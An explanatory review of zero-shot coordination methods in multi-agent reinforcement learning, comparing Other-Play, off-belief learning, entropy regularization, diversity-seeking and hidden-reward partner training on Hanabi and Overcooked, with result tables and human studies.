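Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) instead of J(π₁, π₂), where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random symmetry. In the three-action game, a pair that always plays action 1 now scores 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. A pair that always plays action 3 still scores 1, so agents trained with Other-Play learn to play action 3.

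*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They get 0.9 every time if they both pull the tenth lever, which stands out, but agents trained by self-play would never choose it.

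In Hanabi, the paper combined Other-Play with SAD and tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it doesn't address symmetries. The paper suggests that it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Other-Play's results also depended on the network, with almost perfect cross-play for the simplest design and worse results for larger ones. Other-Play scores in later papers vary even more. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 21.77 in cross-play, while *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports 23.97 in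 self-play and only 6.26 in cross-play.

Other-Play needs someone to specify the game's symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but could be hard in a game whose symmetries nobody has worked out. Agents trained with Other-Play can also still form arbitrary conventions that don't break any symmetry. One of the SAD agents trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention still works when the colours are relabelled, but a partner from another training run has no way of knowing it.

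In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that this weakness is general. Several incompatible policies can all achieve the highest possible Other-Play score, and the method does not consistently choose between them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the combination is optimal when players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. But zero-shot coordination is supposed to make arbitrary tie-breaking unnecessary, so they concluded that this formal problem does not capture the original aim.

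### Off-belief learning: ignoring what a hint might imply

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues call the literal content of a hint "grounded information". Their method trains agents on this content first, then adds further meaning in a controlled way.

The agent learns a new policy, π₁, from a starting policy, π₀, which usually acts at random. At every step, training treats all past actions as π₀'s and all future actions as π₁'s. A random player hints "green" regardless of whether the card is playable, so the hint reveals only that the card is green. Under π₁, the partner can still use that fact sensibly, so sharing useful facts can improve the score.

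In Hanabi, one training step looks like this:

1. A separate network, the belief model, learns to predict a player's hidden hand from the history of the game, on the assumption that π₀ took every past action.
2. The agent chooses an action in the real game.
3. The belief model draws a new hand that is consistent with the hints so far.
4. A simulator replays the action with this imagined hand, and the partner responds using π₁.
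5. The agent learns from the rewards in the imagined game and ignores those in the real one.

Suppose an agent starts hinting "red" whenever its partner's newest card is playable. In self-play, the partner learns to play that card, which reinforces the code. In off-belief learning, the newest card in the imagined hand may well be unplayable, so playing it isn't reliably rewarded and the code never forms.

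Hu and colleagues tested this in a small game. The first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, give up 5 points to show the pet to the second player, or leave the game for 1 point. The second player can guess the pet, which earns the pair 10 points if right and loses them 10 if wrong, or leave for 0.5 points. Self-play agents learned to signal the pet with the light, but in cross-play their codes matched in only about half the pairings, which scored 10, while the rest scored −10. Off-belief agents gave up the 5 points to reveal the pet and scored 5 with every partner.

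Off-belief learning treats only the partner's past actions as random, which makes it different from training against a random partner. A random partner would also guess at random after seeing the pet, so giving up 5 points to show it would gain nothing. Agents trained that way left the game for 1 point instead.

Hu and colleagues proved that only one π₁ is possible for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate runs should therefore learn the same policy, apart from training errors. In two-player Hanabi, the grounded agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows how well players can do without any conventions. The agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played.

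The method can then use π₁ as the starting policy for a second level. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past hints came from a level-1 agent, which tends to point out useful cards, so it can infer more from a hint than its literal content. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. These agents use conventions, but each level derives them from the level below rather than from chance events in a particular training run.

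The proof covers games in which players take turns. In a one-step game where both players move at once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Researchers can get around this by ordering the moves and hiding each one until both players have chosen. In the driving game, however, neither driver has a reason to prefer left or right, so this would give a unique policy that picks a side at random, and two drivers following it would still collide half the time.

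### High entropy regularization

Forkel and colleagues found a much simpler remedy. Policy gradient methods usually include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads probability over actions. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. Researchers normally keep it small, just large enough to encourage exploration.

The effect of a larger α can be worked out for the three-action game. Training comes to rest where the log-odds between any two actions equal the difference in their expected payoffs divided by α. This is the logit rule for noisy choice, with λ = 1/α. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of actions 1 and 2, a resting point satisfies

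log(p₁/p₂) = 4(p₁ − p₂)/α

Choosing actions 1 and 2 with equal probability always satisfies this equation. Solutions in which the players favour one of the two exist only when α is below about 1.10. Above that value, every run ends at the same policy. At the threshold, each player chooses action 3 about 45% of the time and the other two about 27% each. In experiments, Forkel and colleagues found that the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

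Such a random policy is not very useful, so it is made greedy after training, meaning it always takes its most likely action. Here that is action 3, which scores 1 with any partner.

They prove that every finite, fully cooperative game has such a threshold. Above it, the policy gradient with the entropy bonus has a single resting point, and training reaches it from any start. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the game gives a policy that is also a resting point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, so the policy cannot break the symmetry. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't need a list of symmetries.

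The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action in every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence with noisy gradients and steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still believe it is true. The bonus must apply only to the current choice. If it also rewards entropy at later steps, agents may break a symmetry just to reach a situation where they can act more randomly.

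Their experiments used large neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained agents on Hanabi with PPO and made the policies greedy afterwards. The high coefficient was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
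| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, changing this one coefficient raised the cross-play score from almost nothing to 24.10 and lowered the self-play score by 0.25 points. A network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. A two-player run of the method took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

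The two-player comparison is less certain than the others. Each figure comes from only four runs, and the paper's appendix gives a cross-play score of 22.78, not 15.45, for what appear to be the same settings at α = 0.01. Relying too heavily on the value function's predictions also brought the problem back, even with α still at 0.05. One such setting gave 24.43 in self-play and 7.94 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a value function whose errors favour one convention can push the policy towards it.

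In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving as α rose to 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. This may explain why *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reported very low cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit even with a coefficient of 0.05, which it described as high.

### Where high entropy fails

A high coefficient prevents agents from learning any strategy that works only if the partner is reliable. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the pet game in which revealing the pet loses 3 points and either player can leave with 1 point. Revealing the pet scores 7 and is the best policy that treats cats and dogs alike. Their agents found it with α between 8.1 and 8.5.

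With the penalty for revealing the pet raised to 8, that policy would still have scored 2, but agents above the threshold left the game for 1 point. With α at 8.3, a second player who can see the pet names it correctly only about 70% of the time, so revealing it earns about 6.6 points on average before the penalty. That justifies a penalty of 3 but not 8. Making the policy greedy afterwards doesn't help, because the first player has already learned to leave.

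The method can also fail to select an action that stands out. Suppose players get 3 points for matching on action 1 or action 2, 2 points for matching on action 3, and nothing otherwise. Other-Play would select action 3 and score 2. High entropy makes actions 1 and 2 equally likely and action 3 less likely, so greedy players choose at random between the first two and average 1.5.

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players look at hidden cards and move them into groups by colour. In this game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Forkel and colleagues conclude that useful coordination may be impossible above the threshold in Yokai, though other training settings might give better results.

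The theorem doesn't cover the stag hunt, because its players have separate rewards, but noisy choice has the same drawback there. Separately trained players would be fully compatible, but they would settle on Hare-Hare, which gives both a lower reward than Stag-Stag.

### Looking for incompatible conventions on purpose

Separate training runs can also learn the same convention. Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently learn to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. To get an agent with a different convention, Hu and colleagues added a reward for colour hints early in training. This agent, Color Bot, averaged 4.05 points when paired with Other-Play agents. Adding this reward works like reward randomization, except that the researchers chose the altered reward by hand.

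A more general approach rewards a new policy for scoring well in self-play and penalizes it for scoring well in cross-play with existing policies. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, prefer this to randomizing rewards because nobody has to specify which rewards to vary. The resulting policies can serve as partners for testing or training other agents.

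Low cross-play is also a better target than unusual behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues built Blind Bandits, a game in which two players each make a series of left-or-right moves without seeing the other's. Many sequences lead to one outcome, S, and all of them are compatible, while a single convention leads to another outcome, G. A method that rewarded differences in behaviour typically kept finding new routes to S. Penalizing cross-play removes the benefit of these variations, because a new S policy scores as well with the old one as with itself. With this penalty, the second policy reliably learned G.

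### How agents learn to sabotage strangers

An agent can get a low cross-play score more easily by learning to recognize its training partner, cooperating with it, and sabotaging the game with any other partner. Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition signal a handshake. In Overcooked, one chef might put a plate in an odd place at the start, and a partner from the same run would pick it up. If the plate stays where it is, the first chef treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score, and two policies with a low cross-play score may otherwise cook in exactly the same way.

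Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured how often this happens. They started from four existing policies:

- Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that relies on rank hints
- Color Bot
- Clone Bot, which learned to imitate people's games on an online board game site
- an off-belief agent

For each of these, they trained baseline agents that spent three quarters of their games in self-play and the rest playing with the existing policy, where the rewards were reversed. The baseline agents scored almost 24 in self-play and practically zero with the policy they were trained to differ from.

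To check whether the baseline agents had found a new convention, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card it knew was unplayable. The baseline agents did this 1 to 2.5 times per game, while an ordinary off-belief agent does it about once every 17 games. The baseline agents also sabotaged games with policies they had never met in training. They were responsible for 2.67 of the three lives lost per game, so the low scores came mostly from their own deliberate mistakes.

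### Hiding the partner's identity

Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, tries to remove the incentive for sabotage by hiding which partner the agent has. It builds on off-belief learning, which replaces each real step with an imagined one. At every step, the imagined partner is the existing policy with probability λ and the agent's own policy otherwise. If it is the existing policy, the reward changes sign and the belief model reinterprets the whole history as if that policy had taken every past action. Either partner can follow the same history, so the agent can't use the history to tell whether a bad move will be rewarded.

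Training goes through seven levels. λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero, so the last levels are ordinary off-belief learning with no penalty for cross-play. These last levels are similar to fine-tuning in RPG. The agents kept their new conventions through them, which is good evidence that the conventions are stable without the penalty.

The table compares ADVERSITY with the baseline. Both methods scored about 24 in self-play.

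| Existing policy | Baseline: score with it | Baseline: cross-play between seeds | Baseline: sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: score with it | ADVERSITY: cross-play between seeds | ADVERSITY: sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
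| Off-belief agent | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

The method succeeds most clearly with agents trained to differ from Rank Bot. They use colour hints to point out playable cards, and agents trained from different seeds learn nearly the same convention. In one set of pairings, such an agent scored 2.21 with Rank Bot but 19.84 with Color Bot and 20.57 with the off-belief agent, as expected of a player with a colour convention. The corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 or less with all three. Results were much less consistent for agents trained to differ from Color Bot or the off-belief agent, and the method takes a lot of compute.

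ADVERSITY works by redrawing hidden information, so it can't be used in Overcooked, where both players see everything. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, CoMeDi, hides the partner's identity in another way, which they call mixed-play. In each mixed-play episode:

1. The algorithm picks a random time step.
2. Until then, it chooses each action at random from self-play or cross-play. The agent doesn't learn from these moves.
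3. From then on, the agent plays with its own partner and learns from the normal reward.

An agent can no longer conclude from a plate left on the counter that its partner is a stranger, because the normal reward may apply from the next step. If the agent stops cooperating at that point, it loses points in the mixed-play episodes.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, where two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With only the cross-play penalty, an agent stepped off in 16% of cross-play games, and the self-play score was 1.62 out of 2. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, no agent stepped off and the self-play score was 2. When they doubled that weight, the new policy copied the first convention exactly in 24% of games, so too much weight on mixed-play reduces variety.

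They then trained one agent on eight CoMeDi conventions and tested it with 25 people in Overcooked's Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained on conventions found without mixed-play and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. This shows that mixed-play made the conventions more useful, but it doesn't show that the players' own conventions varied much, since 20 of the 25 most often followed the one that plain self-play had found.

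### Requiring every policy to have a reason

Hiding the partner's identity doesn't remove every incentive to sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* shows why with a game in which each player makes one choice and observes nothing.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two natural conventions are A with C and B with E. Each scores 1 in self-play, and they score 0 in cross-play. Replacing C with D in the first convention lowers its self-play score by only 0.1, but lowers one of the two cross-play scores from 0 to −1. The switch is worthwhile if the weight on the cross-play penalty is above 0.1. But D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so nobody trying to score would choose it.

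The paper's solution is to allow only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. D is never a best response, so this rule excludes it. To apply the rule in larger games, Rational Policy Gradient gives each agent a second training partner called a manipulator:

1. The agent trains to get the highest score it can with its manipulator.
2. The algorithm simulates one or more of these updates, then measures how well the updated agents do in self-play and cross-play.
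3. It adjusts the manipulators so that the agents' next updates will raise self-play scores and lower cross-play scores.
4. After training, it discards the manipulators and keeps the agents.

An agent therefore never earns anything by lowering a score. The manipulators can only steer it towards conventions that would be worth learning with some partner. (Agents also train a little with one another, so that they don't fail merely because a partner is unfamiliar.)

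In Overcooked's Cramped Room, CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Agents trained with a plain cross-play penalty scored 240 and 1.25. Both kinds of agent blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both settings. The low cross-play scores were therefore not evidence of incompatible conventions, which agrees with Gessler and colleagues' finding that ordinary agents score almost as well in cross-play as in self-play in this kitchen.

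Cramped Room may still have more than one way to play. When researchers used Rational Policy Gradient to look for weaknesses in a fixed self-play agent, they found a partner that cut its score from 240 to 4.6. The fixed agent relied on both chefs moving clockwise around each other. The new partner went anticlockwise, which is also reasonable, but the fixed agent couldn't adapt.

The best-response rule can allow a policy that blocks the partner. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone, so if one does nothing, every policy for the other scores zero and counts as a best response. The algorithm is stricter than the rule, because an agent gets no reward for learning to block. But the paper offers no guarantee that training ends at policies that satisfy the rule. The method also took about three times as long as a plain cross-play penalty. Its Hanabi experiments used simplified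 versions with three or four colours, so there is no direct comparison with ADVERSITY on the full game.

### Partners from other algorithms, and people

Separately trained agents now coordinate almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi when they come from the same algorithm and differ only in their random seeds, which is how cross-play is usually measured. Forkel and colleagues' best cross-play score is 24.46, up from a previous record of 24.30. No agents can average 25 because some deals make a perfect score impossible.

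Scores fall when the partner comes from somewhere else. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with three policies that had learned in different ways. (Rank Bot is itself one of the Other-Play runs, which explains the high score in the first row.)

| Agent | Cross-play, same algorithm | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
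| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Among other types of agent, the level-4 agent does best with Clone Bot, the most human-like of them, but it still scores seven points less than with other level-4 agents. Part of that loss comes from Clone Bot's mistakes, since two copies of it average only 20.77 together in Cui and colleagues' tests. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) also reports that the leading zero-shot methods do poorly with agents trained by other methods.

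Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different values of α, and these worked together almost perfectly if both values were high and close to each other. They did not pair their agents with off-belief agents, Clone Bot or people. Every run could share the same unusual convention and still get a perfect cross-play score.

The first Other-Play experiments with people show that an agent can score well in cross-play with agents that differ only in their seeds and still do badly with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in that kind of cross-play but 9.15 with people, and 85% of its games with them ended with all three lives lost. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended that way. Both averages with people count the cards played before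 the last life was lost. The Other-Play agent did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

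## Randomized rewards as a source of training partners in Overcooked

The Hanabi methods try to stop agents from learning conventions that a stranger wouldn't share. In Overcooked, researchers more often train one agent with many partners, hoping it will learn to adapt to whichever partner it gets. How well this works depends largely on the partner population, and one way to build that population is to train partners with random rewards.

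### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the standard recipe, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It has two stages:

1. They train 32 agents in self-play, changing only the random seed, and save three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the agent at half its final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners for the cost of 32 training runs.
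2. They freeze these partners and train one new agent to score as highly as it can with partners drawn at random from the 96. The partners never adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

Partners trained from different seeds should follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two chefs meet head-on, and partners taken from different checkpoints have different levels of skill. The new agent's network has memory, so it can observe its partner for a while and adjust.

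The new agent did much better when its training population included checkpoints as well as finished agents. When its partner was a model trained to imitate people, the team made 10.6 deliveries per game with checkpoints in the population and 4.7 without them. With untrained partners, the team made 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the network design as well as the seed gave no further improvement.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with several kinds of agent. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made the most deliveries, and participants preferred it to the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

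### Bonuses for variety

Fictitious co-play relies on random seeds to produce different conventions. Two related methods also reward partners for differing from one another.

The first is maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, designed to reward actions that are rare in the population. Let π̄(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s, averaged over all the partners. Each partner then trains on

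R(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s)

where R is the game's reward and α sets the size of the bonus. If all the partners would take the same action, the bonus is zero. If only one of five would take it, that partner earns α log 5, or about 1.6α. In the second stage, the final agent trains more often with the partners it scores worst with. In tests with a model of human play, MEP with five training runs did better than fictitious co-play with ten in all five original kitchens.

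The second method, trajectory diversity (TrajeDi), also dates from 2021. It compares whole sequences of play instead of single actions, and its bonus is larger the more easily an observer could use those sequences to tell the partners apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can make the gradient estimates very noisy.

The MEP bonus is small compared with the game's score. With the settings used in a later comparison, 12 partners and α = 0.01, a partner that always takes an action none of the others would take would earn a bonus of about 0.025 points per step, or 10 points in a 400-step game. One soup is worth 20 points, so the bonus can make a different route or pot worthwhile, but not a strategy that serves even one soup fewer.

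### A kitchen where every partner cooks onions

A population trained on the game's score may therefore contain no partners that favor slower strategies. Yu, Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup made from three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice.

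When Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every partner in the population learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added an onion and ruined the soup.

Distant Tomato presents almost the reverse of the problem in the stag hunt, where policy gradient keeps reaching the poorer equilibrium and researchers want the better one. In Distant Tomato, training reliably finds the better way to play, but the final agent also needs practice with partners who play the poorer way, because some people will play that way.

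Strouse and colleagues had already warned that fictitious co-play may produce poor partners when a game's reward doesn't match how people approach the task. They thought the same would be true of any method that doesn't use human data.

The lack of flexibility extends from ingredients to the division of work. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners who do only part of the work. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched onions, a self-play agent didn't fetch any either, so the pair had nothing to serve. Agents trained with fictitious co-play and MEP also concentrated on plating.

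### Hidden-utility self-play

Yu and colleagues' answer was hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which creates partners with preferences of their own. Three of them, Chao Yu, Yu Wang and Yi Wu, had also worked on RPG. In HSP, one player trains on a hidden reward, while the other trains on the game's score without seeing the hidden reward. As in RPG, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of events. The group proves that for any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner, some hidden reward fits it.

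The method has five steps:

1. Draw 36 sets of weights at random. In the onion-only kitchens, for example, putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and a completed order may be worth nothing.
2. For each set, train a biased partner on the hidden reward alongside a helper that trains on the game's score. Keep only the biased partner.
3. Remove near-duplicates, since many different weights lead to the same behaviour. The algorithm counts how often each event happens in each pair's games. It then picks 18 biased partners one at a time, always adding the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen.
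4. Add 18 partners trained on the game's score, consisting of three checkpoints from each of six MEP runs.
5. Train the final agent on the game's score with partners drawn at random from these 36. The policy doesn't see its partner's weights, so it has to work out from the partner's moves what kind of partner it has.

RPG gives both players the altered reward and then fine-tunes them on the original game. HSP does not fine-tune its biased partners, because doing so could remove the habits that make them useful as training partners, such as leaving dishes on the counter.

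In Distant Tomato, the choice of possible rewards steered the search toward tomatoes. The weights were 0, 10 or 20 for picking up a tomato and −5, 0 or 5 for picking up an onion, so tomatoes paid more than onions in seven of the nine combinations. The population was therefore very likely to include agents that favored tomatoes.

The final agent in this kitchen also received extra rewards for helping with tomato soup. It earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and still had room, provided its partner wasn't already carrying one. These rewards shrank during training but never fell below half their original size. The comparison methods used the same rewards, but their agents would have had little chance to earn them with partners who cooked only onions.

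### Tests with models, scripts and people

HSP improved little on MEP when paired with models trained to imitate people. Averaged over the two starting positions, it scored 259 in Asymmetric Advantages, compared with 248 for MEP. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored about 3 points less than MEP. The details of training mattered far more than the hidden rewards. In Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' own version of MEP scored about twice as much as the best results in earlier papers.

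They argue that these models reproduce only a narrow part of what people do, so they also wrote scripted partners with strong habits. The table shows average scores for five of the ten combinations of kitchen and script. Many Orders is a kitchen with three pots, where players can fill orders for onion, tomato and mixed soups.

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
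|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, otherwise delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |

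With the partner who only adds tomatoes, the HSP agent's team served about 14 soups per game, while the other teams served about one. This is strong evidence that a population trained on the game's score can lack a way of playing that hidden rewards can produce.

The scripts were new to the agent, and Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts' event counts differed from those of the training partners. But the same researchers chose both the scripts and the reward weights with players who prefer tomatoes in mind. The result shows that HSP can prepare an agent for a preference the researchers expected, but not how the agent would handle one they hadn't thought of.

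Sixty volunteers took part in the human study, 12 for each kitchen, and over 90% had never played Overcooked. They first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score they could get. The researchers slowed the agents down so that people could keep up. The table gives the average scores from those 24 games.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
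|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP was clearly better in Counter Circuit, where its team served about one more soup per game than the next best, and in Many Orders, where it used the middle pot more. It had the lowest average in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, but the differences there were small compared with the variation between games (standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points), so the four methods are best regarded as equal in that kitchen.

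The likely reason is that people who want a high score cook onions, which all four agents can do. But when its partner started a tomato soup, the HSP agent correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game, while the others never added any. It also added the wrong ingredient less often, 0.21 times per game compared with about 0.4 for the others.

Yu and colleagues consider people's opinions a better measure than the score, because a person with a preference may not be trying to maximize points. After free play, participants preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

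### What filtering and mixing contribute

Yu and colleagues tested the effects of removing near-duplicates from the population and including MEP partners in it. These scores come from games with the models of human play, again averaged over both positions.

| Partner population | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 filtered biased partners and 18 MEP partners (HSP) | 259 | 160 | 107 |
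| 36 unfiltered biased partners and 18 MEP partners | 260 | 139 | 84 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners | 264 | 158 | 97 |

Filtering seems to help, since keeping all 36 biased partners lowered the score by more than 20 points in two of the three kitchens. This may be because near-duplicates take up training time and pull the final agent towards the behaviour most common among them.

The evidence for mixing in MEP partners is weaker. Yu and colleagues recommend it because HSP beats the population in the last row, but that population also lacks filtering. The last two rows differ only in whether they include the 18 MEP partners, and scores are lower with those partners in every kitchen. The right comparison would be a population of only filtered biased partners, which they don't report.

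Training with such different partners also needs a lot of data for each update. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became unstable and failed altogether in three kitchens, so Yu and colleagues used 300.

### Varied rewards and voting agents

Partners can also differ because their developers trained them differently. Soups are rare early in training, so developers often add small rewards for useful intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Two agents that both aim to serve soup may have learned from different intermediate rewards. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, prepare agents for such partners by varying six reward weights between 0 and 10. Three weights are for putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup, and the other three are for being close to the dish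 dispenser, a pot or soup.

They compared four ways to choose ten sets of weights:

- **Random:** draw every weight independently.
- **Stratified grid:** divide the range of each weight into ten equal parts and use each part exactly once, so that the ten sets cover the whole range.
- **Surrogate network:** train a small network on 41 earlier sets to predict the game score that a set of weights will lead to, then choose the best of 1,000 random sets.
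- **Language model:** give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 examples and the game's code, and ask for ten sets that are both varied and likely to score well.

For each set of weights, TrajeDi trains a population and one agent that plays well with all of its members. The ten resulting agents form an ensemble, which takes the action with the most votes at every step. The test partners came from ordinary training with randomly chosen weights. The table shows the average game score, without the shaping rewards, in three kitchens.

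| | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten TrajeDi agents voting, all with standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting, weights from the language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voting, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
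| Ten voting, surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

The stratified grid and the surrogate network beat the ensemble with standard weights by 62% to 119%. Both sides use voting, so the gain comes from the choice of weights. Voting itself multiplies the score of a single TrajeDi agent by between 1.6 and 3.3.

Some of the gain from the weights may come from agents learning the game better rather than from variety. The surrogate network selects weights that should lead to high scores, and its ten sets were the least varied of the four groups. An ensemble of ten agents that all used the single best set of weights would separate the two effects, but Powell and colleagues didn't include one. The random weights give a cleaner estimate of what variety adds because nobody selected them for performance, and they improved on the standard ensemble by 27% to 51%.

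HSP's low scores don't show that hidden rewards are a worse idea than varied shaping, because a single HSP agent was compared with ten agents that voted. A fairer comparison would let ten HSP agents vote too. HSP's result is still disappointing, because it did little better than a single TrajeDi agent even though the test partners had learned from random rewards.

The test partners' weights apply to the same six features as the training weights, so the experiment measures how well agents handle new combinations of familiar incentives. A partner with a habit that these features can't express, such as always walking clockwise, would be a harder test.

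### Random rewards as a test

Random rewards have also become a common way to produce test partners. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used what they call behaviour-preferring rewards to build a widely applicable test for zero-shot coordination. One player receives the game's reward plus or minus points for at most three kinds of event, and the other receives only the game's reward. Including the game's reward in the first player's total discourages sabotage.

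They trained up to 194 candidates this way and discarded any that couldn't deliver a soup even with the partner they had trained with. From the rest, they selected a set whose best responses were as different as possible. Two partners may behave differently and still need the same help, and testing an agent with both then reveals little more than testing it with one. They also added earlier checkpoints of the selected partners to vary the level of skill.

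ZSC-Eval divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of a policy trained for that partner. If the agent scores 60 where that policy scores 80, it gets 0.75. This prevents partners that are easy to score with from dominating the average.

To test whether the test predicts results with people, Wang and colleagues collected games from 145 participants in two kitchens and ranked five training methods by score. They compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

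| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

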